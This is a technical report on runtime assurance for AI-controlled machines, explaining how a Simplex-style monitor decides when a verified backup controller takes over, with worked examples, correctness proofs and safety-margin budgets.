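# Deciding when a backup should take over from an AI controller: designing and verifying the monitor in a runtime assurance system

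## What the monitor decides, and what it needs to know

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a way to keep a machine safe under a controller that nobody has fully verified. A monitor checks the machine many times a second and switches to a simpler, trusted controller before harm becomes unavoidable. Engineers have applied RTA to aircraft, spacecraft, cars, walking robots and robot arms. Interest has grown as controllers have come to include neural networks, because it is very hard to prove anything about how a large network will behave.

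### The parts, and one control cycle

The primary controller runs the machine most of the time. In this report it is an AI, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that it can equally be a human pilot. The backup controller, which ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021) calls the recovery function, does much less. In the F-16 fighter's ground-collision avoidance system, it only rolls the wings level and pulls up. The monitor contains an evaluation model, a function that takes the machine's measured state and the AI's proposed command and determines whether the AI may continue. A switch then connects the chosen controller to the actuators, such as motors, brakes or control surfaces. Engineers call this design, which switches between two complete controllers, the Simplex architecture.

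At the start of each control cycle, software estimates the machine's state from sensor readings. The state includes position, speed and whatever else determines how the machine will move next. The AI proposes a command based on this estimate. The monitor then uses a model of the machine's motion to predict the state that the command would produce by the next cycle, and tests whether the backup could keep the machine safe from that state. If it could, the actuators receive the AI's command unaltered; otherwise, they receive the backup's command.

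Hobbs and colleagues give two versions of the test. In one, engineers work out the acceptable states in advance, and the monitor only looks up whether the predicted state is among them. In the other, the monitor simulates the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted state and accepts the AI's command if the simulated machine breaks no rule and ends in a state where it can remain, such as at rest. Simulating on board avoids the advance analysis, which can become intractable for complicated machines, but it takes computing time in every cycle, and longer forecasts are more sensitive to noise. The look-up can be very fast. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, did most of the analysis for a wheeled robot beforehand. Their decision module then took an average of 0.028 milliseconds and at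 most 4.13 milliseconds, under a tenth of the control period.

Some monitors check the system's state instead of the proposed command. In *SOTER*, a programming framework that Desai, Ghosh and colleagues tested on a surveillance drone, the monitor samples the state once per period and checks whether the drone could break its safety rule before the next sample. If it could, the backup takes over.

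The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. An unlatched design does this as soon as the danger test clears. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a separate release condition holds, which may be that a fixed time has passed, that the machine has reached a particular configuration or that a human operator has approved the return.

### A car and a wall

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car driving towards a wall, with the single rule that it must not hit the wall. When the car is two feet away and travelling at 100 miles per hour, it hasn't yet broken the rule, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A monitor that checked only whether the car had broken the rule would therefore be useless.

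The constraint set contains the states that break no safety rule at this moment. The safe set is the subset of those states from which the backup controller can keep the machine inside the constraint set from then on. The car two feet from the wall is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

Suppose, for example, that the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and that the backup only brakes, at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 25 metres to stop. The monitor runs ten times a second, and the car is now 27.5 metres from the wall. If the AI proposes to hold its speed, the car will be 25.5 metres away at the next check and will still need 25 to stop, so the monitor can allow the command. If the AI proposes to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car will be slightly less than 25.5 metres away and will need almost 25.8. The backup could no longer stop it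 in time, so the monitor has to refuse the command and brake now. If the monitor allows the car to hold its speed, it will have to refuse the same command at the next check, when the car is 25.5 metres from the wall.

An evaluation model outputs a number like the half metre to spare, and the trigger threshold is the value at which control passes to the backup. In this idealised car, the threshold could be zero.

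In a real car, the monitor's decision is only as reliable as its inputs. It needs the distance, the speed, the proposed command, a model of how the car moves and an estimate of how hard the car can brake. If the monitor assumes braking at 8 metres per second squared but a wet road allows only 6, the stopping distance is more than 33 metres instead of 25, and the monitor will approve commands that leave the car unable to stop in time. Desai and colleagues assume that the state estimates are trustworthy and accurate within known bounds. Most published designs need a similar assumption, and a certifier will want to see it justified.

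Hobbs and colleagues stress that the safe set's size and shape, and even its existence, also depend on the backup controller. If the car's backup can also swerve into an empty lane, some states that were unsafe become safe. A less capable backup therefore reduces performance even if it never takes over, because it shrinks the region in which the AI may operate.

### Missed detections and unneeded takeovers

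Engineers seldom know the safe set exactly, so they approximate it. According to Jäger and colleagues, an estimate that is too large is unsafe, and one that is too small makes the monitor switch to the backup too early.

A demand is an occasion on which the AI would cause harm unless the monitor acted. A missed detection is a demand on which the monitor does not act in time. An unneeded takeover, also called a false alarm or nuisance activation, is a switch to the backup when no harm was coming. If the null hypothesis is that no harm is coming, a missed detection is a type II error and an unneeded takeover is a type I error.

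Even a monitor with a perfect safe set can trigger unneeded takeovers, because it checks what the backup could still do, while the need for a takeover depends on what the AI would have done. For example, an AI that is about to steer around the wall can safely come within 25 metres of it at full speed, but a monitor whose backup only brakes will interrupt it every time. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a takeover was needed, because once the backup has braked, nobody sees what the AI would have done next.

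The acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms depend on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues use lift doors as an example. Failing to detect a person in the doorway is serious, while a false alarm is a minor inconvenience because there are nearly always stairs. False alarms matter more on the F-16, where one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A monitor that is off misses every case where the backup is needed, so designers cannot make a system safer simply by making its monitor more sensitive.

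### Where the design came from

Simplex began as a way to change control software without stopping the factory. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant where the last attempt to modify the control code had shut down the whole process. The line manager afterwards refused improvements that the research department had already demonstrated. The usual protection, running the same program on several computers and having them vote, did not help because every copy has the same design errors. Voting also blocks upgrades, because if engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them, and if they upgrade the majority and the new program has a bug, the system fails. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) repeats the objection about shared design errors for learned components, in which correlated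 design faults are common.

Sha and colleagues proposed letting the new controller differ from the old one and leaving it in charge as long as the plant stayed within stated limits. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer keeps balanced on its end, and invited the audience to put any bugs they liked into the control program while it ran. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) worked through the control problems that arise and applied the design to thin-film deposition in semiconductor manufacturing.

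Lui Sha gave the general argument in a 2001 article, which Foo's slides, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise. Sha argued that complexity leads to bugs, that each further unit of effort adds less reliability than the one before, and that effort is limited. He modelled the chance that a program runs without failure over a given time as R = e^(−C/E), where C is the program's complexity and E is the effort spent on it. With C = 1 and E = 10, one program has a reliability of about 0.90. Splitting the same effort among three teams and taking a majority vote of their programs lowers reliability to about 0.83, even on the generous assumption that the three fail independently. The formula is a convenient one that fits Sha's premises, so the figures don't describe any real system. The model supports a preference for spending effort on a small core that guarantees the critical functions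 rather than on several complicated versions of everything.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, compares checking a sorting program with checking a machine's controller. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They can run the fast one, check that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the output is wrong or late. With a steering command, there may be no way to tell whether it is correct, but the monitor only needs to know that the simple controller can recover from the state the command leads to. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others.

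Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years by then. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can stabilise.

This design is attractive for AI because the safety argument rests on the small trusted parts. According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt these parts, that the parts run on time, and that they work correctly under every fault the designers have allowed for, but they need not verify the AI. Hobbs and colleagues observe that the proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes, which matters a good deal for a network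 that its makers keep retraining. More generally, Crenshaw (2008) writes in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* that the combined system keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of the other. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still use the design in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, where a Simplex layer is the runtime part of their plan for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

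The quality of the AI still matters. Hobbs and colleagues warn that RTA should add to confidence in the primary controller, not substitute for it. The more mistakes the AI makes, the more the monitor has to catch, and the more chances it has to miss one.

### Switching and filtering

Another way to restrain an AI controller is a command filter, which keeps the AI in charge and alters each command as little as safety allows. In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the AI's that keeps the machine in the safe set. In the example of the car at 27.5 metres, the AI commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. A switch would respond by braking fully, while a filter using the same safe set would let the car accelerate at just under 2 metres per second squared. That would use up the margin and force the filter to brake hard in the next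 cycle, so designers usually make filters start trimming commands earlier.

The literature disagrees about whether switching or filtering runs more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with chatter, which is rapid flicking between commands, and write that filters eliminate it. Jäger and colleagues write that near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations turn a filter's constraint on and off and wear out the actuators. Both effects seem real, since Hobbs and colleagues are describing how a filter's output varies in a well-behaved mathematical model, and Jäger and colleagues are describing what noise can do near a boundary. A latched switch avoids most of the chatter by staying with the backup for a while.

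The two methods differ more clearly in computation. A filter has to solve its optimisation problem on time in every cycle. Jäger and colleagues consider this hard to guarantee for some kinds of machine, and the problem may have no solution just when the machine needs one. A switch has a ready-made command to fall back on, but it takes all control away from the AI even when a slight correction would have been enough. A third option, blending, gradually shifts weight from one controller to the other, but the mixture can behave in ways that neither controller would alone, which makes it harder to certify.

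From here on, this report covers switching, although filters also need a safe set and share many of the same difficulties. Anyone certifying a switching monitor needs its designers to answer three questions. Is the rule right, so that passing the test means the backup can still save the machine? Do the thresholds allow for sensor errors, late commands and brakes that don't match the model? What happens when the monitor itself fails?

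## When a switching rule can be proved correct

A switching rule is correct if the machine never leaves the constraint set, whatever commands the AI proposes. Three conditions are enough to guarantee this:

- Start: the machine begins in the safe set.
- Backup: from every state in the safe set, the backup keeps the machine in the safe set, which lies wholly inside the constraint set.
- Switching: at each check, the monitor leaves the AI in control for another period only if every state the machine could reach in that period is in the safe set.

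The proof is by induction over the monitor's checks. Suppose the machine is in the safe set at one check. If the monitor leaves the AI in control, the switching condition guarantees that the machine stays in the safe set through the next check. If the monitor hands control to the backup, the backup condition guarantees the same, so in both cases the argument applies again at the next check. The start condition puts the machine in the safe set at the first check, so it is in the set at every later moment, and every state in the set obeys the safety rules.

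The argument does not depend on how the AI chooses its commands. Desai and colleagues prove a version of this theorem for SOTER by considering every state that any controller could reach, so they only need to know the range of commands the AI can issue. They note that using the AI's actual behaviour would make the analysis more precise, but they could then no longer treat the AI as a black box. A monitor that tests the proposed command gains some of this precision easily, because it only has to consider where that one command could lead.

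The monitor must look further ahead if the backup is slower to act. In SOTER, the controllers and the monitor run on separate timetables, so the backup may issue its first command some time after the monitor decides to switch. Desai and colleagues therefore let the AI continue only if the machine would stay safe for two periods under any commands. One period covers the wait until the next check, and the other the wait until the backup acts.

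*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly weaker switching condition. The machine must break no safety rule between checks, and the backup must be able to recover it at the next check. This is still enough, because the monitor cannot intervene between checks. The AI can pass briefly through states that the backup could not handle, as long as it has left them by the next check.

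The reasoning also works for limits unrelated to collisions. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues applied it to the battery of a simulated rover that has no map. The backup turns the rover around and retraces the recorded path to the last charging station. The rover may go on only if the battery holds more than it needs for one more period at maximum power, a half turn, the return over that period's travel, and the return over the path already covered since the station. The first three take 2.03, 1.52 and 2.03 units of a full charge of 100. In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units left and reached the station with 0.07. The rule therefore left almost no charge unused, but the simulation assumed no errors in movement or position, and a real rover would need a reserve for them.

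### The rule worked out for one machine

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate their algorithms on the double integrator, the standard model of a mass pushed along a line by a force. This is the same problem as the car and the wall, with simpler numbers. The obstacle is at position 0, so an approaching machine has a negative position x₁. Its speed towards the obstacle is x₂, and the controller chooses an acceleration u between −1 and 1. The backup always chooses −1.

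From speed x₂, the backup needs a distance of x₂²/2 to stop, and it has −x₁ available. Doubling both and subtracting gives the evaluation model for an approaching machine:

h = −2x₁ − x₂²

The quantity h is twice the distance that would be left after a full stop, and the machine is in the safe set when h is zero or more.

As the machine approaches, h changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u). Under full braking h stays constant, so the backup condition holds. Every other command makes h fall, and full acceleration makes it fall fastest. After one decision period D of full acceleration, the position is x₁ + x₂D + D²/2 and the speed is x₂ + D, so the new value of h is h − 4x₂D − 2D². The monitor can therefore allow full acceleration only if h is at least 4x₂D + 2D². Checking the value at the end of the period is enough because h falls throughout it.

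Suppose the machine starts at rest at −1.75, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the AI always proposes full acceleration. After t seconds, the speed is t and h is 3.5 − 2t². At 1.2 seconds, h is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.50, so the AI continues. At 1.3 seconds, h has dropped to 0.12 and the threshold has risen to 0.54, so the monitor switches to the backup. If the backup stays in charge until the machine stops, the machine will be 0.06 short of the obstacle.

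A monitor that waited for h to turn negative would let the AI continue at 1.3 seconds, because h is still 0.12. At 1.4 seconds h is −0.42 and the machine needs 0.21 more room than it has, so it hits the obstacle at a speed of about 0.65. The monitor fails even though its safe set is exactly right, because it tests the present state rather than the state at the next check.

| Rule | Switches at | Where full braking would bring the machine to rest |
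|---|---|---|
| Wait until h is negative | 1.4 s | 0.21 past the obstacle |
| Look one period ahead | 1.3 s | 0.06 short |
| Look two periods ahead, as Desai and colleagues do | 1.2 s | 0.31 short |
| Look one period ahead, checking every 0.01 s | 1.32 s | less than 0.01 short |

The 0.06 to spare is partly luck. The rule guarantees only that h will not be negative, and from a slightly different starting point the machine could stop with nothing to spare. Checking more often reduces the room the rule wastes but adds no guaranteed margin.

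### Computing the safe set beforehand

For the double integrator, h follows from school physics. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers who want an explicit safe set have to search for a function that is negative wherever a safety rule is broken and that never goes from positive to negative under the backup. Hobbs and colleagues cite Nagumo's theorem as the test. For reasonably smooth functions and motions, it is enough to show that h is not decreasing under the backup wherever h is zero, because the machine then cannot cross the boundary.

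Lyapunov analysis can supply such functions by finding an energy-like quantity that the backup always reduces. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a damped spring whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. The quantity V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² falls at the rate 0.2x₁² + 2x₂², so if V starts below 1, it stays below 1. The states with V below 1 form an ellipse inside the permitted square, so h = 1 − V is a valid evaluation model. The ellipse covers about 69 per cent of the square. Some states outside it are also safe, such as position 0.95 at rest, but the monitor would treat them as unsafe and switch to the backup needlessly.

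Barrier certificates have weaker conditions. The function h need not improve everywhere under the backup, as long as it cannot cross zero, so the safe set can take other shapes. Damare and colleagues use two methods to find such a function. The first starts from a Lyapunov ellipse and expands it by sum-of-squares optimisation, which works only when polynomials describe the machine's motion. The second trains a small neural network as a candidate for h, then uses an optimiser to search for any state where the candidate breaks the conditions. If the optimiser finds one, training resumes from that example. The guarantee does not depend on the training, because the optimiser checks the finished function.

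Damare and colleagues turn h into a switching rule by predicting its value one period ahead with a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the present value and its rates of change. They then subtract a bound on the extrapolation error. The monitor switches to the backup if the result is zero or less, or if the machine is so close to its operating limits that the error bound might not hold. The calculation is fast enough to run in every cycle, and they used it to guard a neural network that regulates voltage in a simulated microgrid, a small local power network.

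However, the proof treats the predicted value at the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period. This is correct if the expansion uses only the first rate of change. With more terms, the predicted curve could dip below zero and recover before the next check, so a designer would also have to test its lowest point.

Reachability analysis computes the safe set more directly, by working out which states the backup can recover from. Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equations gives the exact boundary, but the usual method lays a grid over every state variable. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Methods that need less computation move whole sets of states forward in time and enclose the result in a simple shape at each step. The shape includes states that the machine cannot reach, and the excess accumulates. This accumulation, called the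 wrapping effect, makes the certified set smaller than it needs to be.

Jäger and colleagues combine two of these techniques for their wheeled robot. They first establish a small core region in which neighbouring trajectories under the backup converge. They then use reachability analysis to show that the backup can bring the robot safely into the core from states further out, and extend the region piece by piece. They do this separately for different operating conditions, and the decision module assembles the pieces that fit the robot's current conditions. This avoids using a single precomputed set, which would have to be small enough for the worst conditions the robot might meet.

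### Simulating the backup instead

With an implicit safe set, the monitor simulates the backup's manoeuvre on board instead of using a formula for the set's boundary. The simulated machine must finish in a terminal set, a small region where engineers already know that the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its terminal set may be a circle that it can fly repeatedly. A spacecraft can finish in an orbit that stays clear of other objects.

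The terminal set allows a simulation of a few seconds to support a claim about all future time. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove this in two steps. The simulation shows that the machine is safe until it reaches the terminal set, and the backup then keeps it there. The backup condition follows almost automatically. If the backup's trajectory from one state passes the test, the trajectory from any later point on it also passes, because it consists of the rest of the same path and more time in the terminal set.

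For the double integrator, the terminal set can be all states in which the machine is short of the obstacle and either at rest or moving away from it. At 1.2 seconds, the monitor simulates 0.1 seconds of the AI's acceleration followed by full braking. The simulated machine stops 0.06 short of the obstacle, so the monitor accepts the command. At 1.3 seconds, the same simulation ends 0.21 past the obstacle, so the monitor switches to the backup. The formula gave the same decision, and Hobbs and colleagues found nearly identical behaviour when they simulated the explicit and implicit switches from this starting point.

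The forecast has to be long enough for the backup to finish its manoeuvre. If the monitor simulated only 1 second of braking, it could not confirm a stop from any speed above 1. It would switch at 1.0 seconds and leave the machine 0.75 short of the obstacle. A forecast that is too short reduces performance but not safety. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which the safe set is just the terminal set when the forecast has zero length and grows as the forecast gets longer.

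A computer can test a simulated trajectory only at separate moments. *SafeSpace* (2026) points out that this relaxes the true safe set, so the monitor may accept states that it should reject. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second moves a metre between samples 0.1 seconds apart, so the check could miss a lamp post between two samples. Hobbs and colleagues consider sampling sufficient for most practical purposes, but they acknowledge that it does not strictly prove the result. Designers can address this problem by sampling more finely, or by shrinking the permitted region by at least as much as the machine could stray between samples.

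An implicit set avoids most of the advance analysis. It also adapts more easily than an explicit set when obstacles move or the machine's load changes, because engineers can update the simulation without recomputing a boundary. But the monitor must finish a simulation on time in every cycle. If the model includes disturbances, the monitor must follow a set of possible trajectories, and Jäger and colleagues warn that the computing time is then hard to bound on small onboard processors. Many designs combine the two kinds of set, since a larger terminal set computed in advance allows a shorter simulation on board.

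Simulation can also help avoid some unneeded takeovers, such as those that interrupt an AI about to steer round a wall. Agrawal and Panagou's gatekeeper tries later switching times as well as the next check. It simulates the AI's planned path up to the switch, followed by the backup's manoeuvre, and looks for a combination that is safe throughout. If the AI will have steered clear of the wall in two seconds, the monitor may find that braking is safe from there and let the AI continue. If no new combination passes, the machine keeps following the last one that did.

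Kim and colleagues prove that this method leaves the AI in control in every state where the next-check test would, and possibly in more. However, the monitor needs an accurate prediction of what the AI will do for the next few seconds. That is reasonable when the AI is a planner that publishes its path and a reliable controller follows it, but much less so when the AI is a neural network that chooses a new command every cycle, since its commands may differ from those the monitor simulated.

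### Black-Box Simplex: checking the backup's plan in flight

All these designs need a backup that engineers can trust from every state in the safe set, and for a complicated machine this may be as hard to build as the safe set itself. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement. Their monitor always holds a stored plan, which is a list of commands that it has already checked. Each cycle then has five steps:

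1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The backup writes a new plan that begins with the AI's command and continues with commands of its own.
3. The monitor simulates the new plan. It checks that the machine would break no rule while following it, and would go on breaking none if it repeated the last command for ever.
4. If the new plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
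5. The actuators receive the first command in the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command from the list.

This proof is also an induction, but over plans instead of states. If the stored plan is safe from the present state, then what remains of it after the first command is safe from the next state. The monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, so it always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are wrong or stop responding. The engineers have to supply only the initial plan. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* describes this as much easier than building a backup that works from every state the AI might reach. For robots that begin at rest, the initial plan is to stay where they are.

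A monitor that rejected every new plan would satisfy the safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about performance. The AI keeps full control if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the backup always finds such a plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Few real backups can always find a safe plan, but the theorem is still useful for diagnosis. If the monitor overrides a command that left a safe plan available, either the backup failed to find one or the monitor failed to confirm that it was safe.

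Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation with robots crossing from one side of a circle to the other while staying at least 1.7 units apart. They weakened both controllers by cutting short the optimisation that produces the commands. In a run with seven robots, the backup produced a plan at the eleventh step that would have sent two robots across each other's paths. The monitor rejected it, and all seven robots got out safely by following the plan stored one step earlier. In a run with twelve robots, the monitor fell back on the stored plan ten times, and no two robots came closer than 1.724 units.

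The safety theorem for Black-Box Simplex is sound, but it relies on the monitor recognising a safe plan, and the test in the robot study can accept an unsafe one. It accepts the end of a plan if the straight lines along which the robots are then moving do not cross. Two robots heading towards each other on parallel lines half a unit apart would pass this test and then come within half a unit of each other. The study's backup makes such an ending unlikely because it drives the robots outwards from the circle, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any backup. A correct test would check that no two robots are getting closer together. With Black-Box Simplex, the monitor's definition of a safe ending must therefore be proved correct, instead of the backup.

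In their second study, simulated F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle, and the backup was a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The study used a better test, which required a plan to end with the aircraft flying nearly level and every pair moving apart for several seconds. This ending is safe because two aircraft on straight courses at constant speed that have begun to separate will keep separating.

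With three aircraft controlled by the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other, inside the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, with the required separation set at 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet and so diverted them much less from their intended paths. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

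These results show the logic working on a complicated model with 240 state variables, but they don't establish whether it can run fast enough in practice. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop, and the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. Two seconds of computing would therefore produce about 110 seconds of forecast for one aircraft, or about 7 seconds for each of 15 if a single processor simulated them in turn. The aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the centre of the largest circle. A real fleet would probably need several processors or faster code to avoid following old plans much of the time. Sheikhi and colleagues say that the design does not suit systems whose checks often run out of time.

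Stored plans also cannot correct for a gust of wind as a feedback controller would, because each plan is a fixed list of commands. The monitor can allow for disturbances by computing the set of all states that a plan might lead to, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots. But uncertainty about a robot's speed makes this set grow as the plan runs, so the monitor will reject long plans more often.

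Falling back on a stored plan can also stop a group from finishing its task. Sheikhi and colleagues repeated the robot crossing many times and found that, with 12 robots, an average of 8 per cent reached their destinations, and with 13 or more, none did. When two robots were at risk, the monitor switched every robot to the stored plan, which pushed the whole group outwards, and the cycle repeated. When the monitor instead switched one robot at a time until the combined plan passed the safety check, 99 per cent arrived with 12 robots and 59 per cent with 16. The safety proof covers both versions because the monitor checks the combined plan.

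### What the proof assumes

These theorems apply to a mathematical model in which the state and dynamics are known and commands arrive on time. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantees are invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model. The proofs also cover only the rule as written, so the software that implements it needs separate verification, which may include a machine-checked proof.

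In the double integrator example, a small error in braking force or switching time is enough to make the machine hit the obstacle. When the correct rule hands over to the backup at 1.3 seconds, the machine is 0.905 from the obstacle and needs 0.845 to stop. If the brakes deliver only 90 per cent of the assumed force, it needs 0.939 and overshoots by 0.03. If the switch takes effect one period late, with the AI still accelerating, it overshoots by 0.21, the same as with the monitor that switched only after h turned negative.

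## How thresholds absorb delay, sensor error and model error

The double integrator in the last section hit the obstacle when its brakes were 10 per cent weak, and also when the switch took effect one period late. The remedy is to switch earlier, and designers must decide by how much. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the aviation standard leaves the size of the safety margins to the applicant. A certifier will therefore want to know where each part of the margin comes from and which measurement supports it.

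### The margin budget

Margins are easiest to measure as distances. The monitor can leave the AI in control only if the remaining distance covers the stopping distance, which is v²/2 at speed v, plus an allowance for everything else that could use up distance before the machine stops.

The rule in the last section includes an allowance for the decision period. For a period D, the allowance is a distance of 2vD + D², and the threshold on h is twice that because h counts distance twice. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) derives a similar allowance for command filters that depends on the period and the state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a cruder but common method, which multiplies the period by the fastest rate at which the state can change. If the machine's top speed is 2, h can fall by at most 0.8 in 0.1 seconds, so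 the monitor switches whenever h is below 0.8. This method needs no prediction, but it treats a slow machine as if it were moving at top speed. In the example run, the monitor switches at 1.2 seconds instead of 1.3.

*CIPS* (2026) reverses the calculation and bounds how long a monitor can wait before its next check. In the example, the monitor could wait 1.32 seconds at the start, when the machine is at rest, but only 0.12 seconds after the machine has accelerated for 1.2 seconds.

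Delay lengthens the time during which the AI's commands can still do damage. If the backup's command reaches the actuators one period late, the monitor has to check two periods ahead, as SOTER does. The monitor then switches at 1.2 seconds, the machine keeps accelerating until 1.3 seconds, and it stops 0.06 short of the obstacle, as it did without the delay. If the command happens to arrive on time, the machine stops 0.31 short. Old sensor readings have the same effect as slow actuators, so designers have to count the whole time from measurement to braking.

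To allow for sensor error, the monitor must assume the worst state consistent with the readings. Suppose there is no extra delay, but the position reading may be wrong by up to 0.1 and the speed reading by up to 0.05. The monitor then assumes the machine is 0.1 closer and 0.05 faster than it appears. At 1.1 seconds, h in that state is 0.77 and the threshold is 0.48, so the AI continues. At 1.2 seconds, h is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.52, so the monitor switches. If the readings were exact, the AI loses control one period earlier than necessary, and the machine stops 0.31 short instead of 0.06.

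The same caution prevents a crash if the machine starts 0.04 further back and the readings are off by the maximum error in the dangerous direction. A monitor that treated the readings as exact would let the AI continue at 1.3 seconds, and the machine would overshoot by 0.17. The cautious monitor switches at 1.3 seconds, and the machine stops 0.10 short. With better sensors, whose errors are at most 0.03 and 0.015, the cautious monitor would leave the AI in control until 1.3 seconds in the original run too.

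The backup also needs time to take effect. Brakes have to build up force, and an aircraft that must roll level before pulling up may keep descending while it rolls. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) accounts for this transition in the trigger for robots that must stay inside a tube around a planned path. If the switch takes time λ and changes the robot's error at rate G during that time, the trigger threshold is E − λG, where E is the limit of the tube. With a limit of 1, a switch lasting 0.2 seconds and a G of 0.5, the monitor must act when the predicted error reaches 0.9. If the switch reduces the error from the start, G is negative and the threshold rises above the limit, so the formula alone could let the robot leave the tube before the monitor reacted. The design therefore separately caps how late the switch may come. The formula also includes only the first-order effect of λ,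 so it is not enough on its own for a slow switch.

The table adds up a full budget for the double integrator at a measured speed of 1, using illustrative figures. We assume the change from full acceleration to full braking happens at a steady rate over 0.1 seconds.

| Allowance | What engineers must measure or bound | Room needed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping under full braking | Nominal braking force | 0.50 | 0.50 |
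| Decision period of 0.1 s | The monitor's timetable | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| One extra period of delay | Age of readings, time to reach the actuators | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Position error of 0.1 | Sensor accuracy | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Speed error of 0.05 | Sensor accuracy | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Brakes that take 0.1 s to build up | Actuator response | 0.13 | 1.24 |
| Brakes 10 per cent weak | Spread of braking force | 0.09 | 1.33 |
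| Steady push of 0.05 towards the obstacle | Wind, slope or other disturbance | 0.08 | 1.41 |

In the example run, the machine reaches a speed of 1 after 1.0 seconds, when it is 1.25 from the obstacle. That is less than 1.41, so the monitor switches three periods earlier than the ideal rule. If none of the delays and errors occurs, the machine stops 0.75 short of the obstacle. The allowances total 0.91, nearly twice the braking distance. They also interact, because a machine that is faster than it seems travels further during every delay. Calculating the worst case for all of them together is therefore safer than calculating each one at the nominal speed and adding the results.

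Drone operators use a simpler sum to set the buffer around a planned flight. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from Germany's aviation authority, adds up the errors in satellite positioning, position-holding and the map, the distance flown while reacting, and the distance needed to stop. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 10 metres during a one-second reaction and needs about 5 more to stop if it can tilt by 45 degrees. With errors of 3, 3 and 1 metres, the buffer is 22 metres.

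### Adding worst cases or combining errors statistically

Adding the worst cases together gives a guarantee that always holds, as long as every bound is correct. But the threshold must then leave room for all the errors to reach their limits at once in the dangerous direction, which may almost never happen.

The usual statistical alternative is to square the allowances, add them and take the square root. In the table, the delay and the brake build-up occur at every takeover, so their allowances still count in full. The two sensor errors, the weak brakes and the push vary, so their allowances are combined statistically, which gives 0.17 instead of 0.34. This lowers the room needed at a speed of 1 from 1.41 to about 1.24, just under the 1.25 available, so the AI keeps control for one more period.

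This saving depends on the errors being independent and centred on zero, with roughly linear effects. Even then, the smaller allowance doesn't guarantee enough room. If each limit is three standard deviations of a normally distributed error, about 1 in 740 takeovers at the very edge of the threshold will have too little. Independence is often the weakest assumption. On a wet rail, sliding wheels reduce the braking and can also distort the speed measurement. If the errors always rise together, the correct allowance is the full 0.34. A worn brake is weak at every stop, so its error doesn't average out over many takeovers.

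European railways combine the two methods. The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises a human driver and applies the emergency brake if the train would otherwise pass a speed or distance limit. *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), from the EU's railway agency (ERA), explains that the onboard computer recalculates the stopping distance several times a second. It assumes the worst case for the error in measured speed and for the train's motion while the brakes build up.

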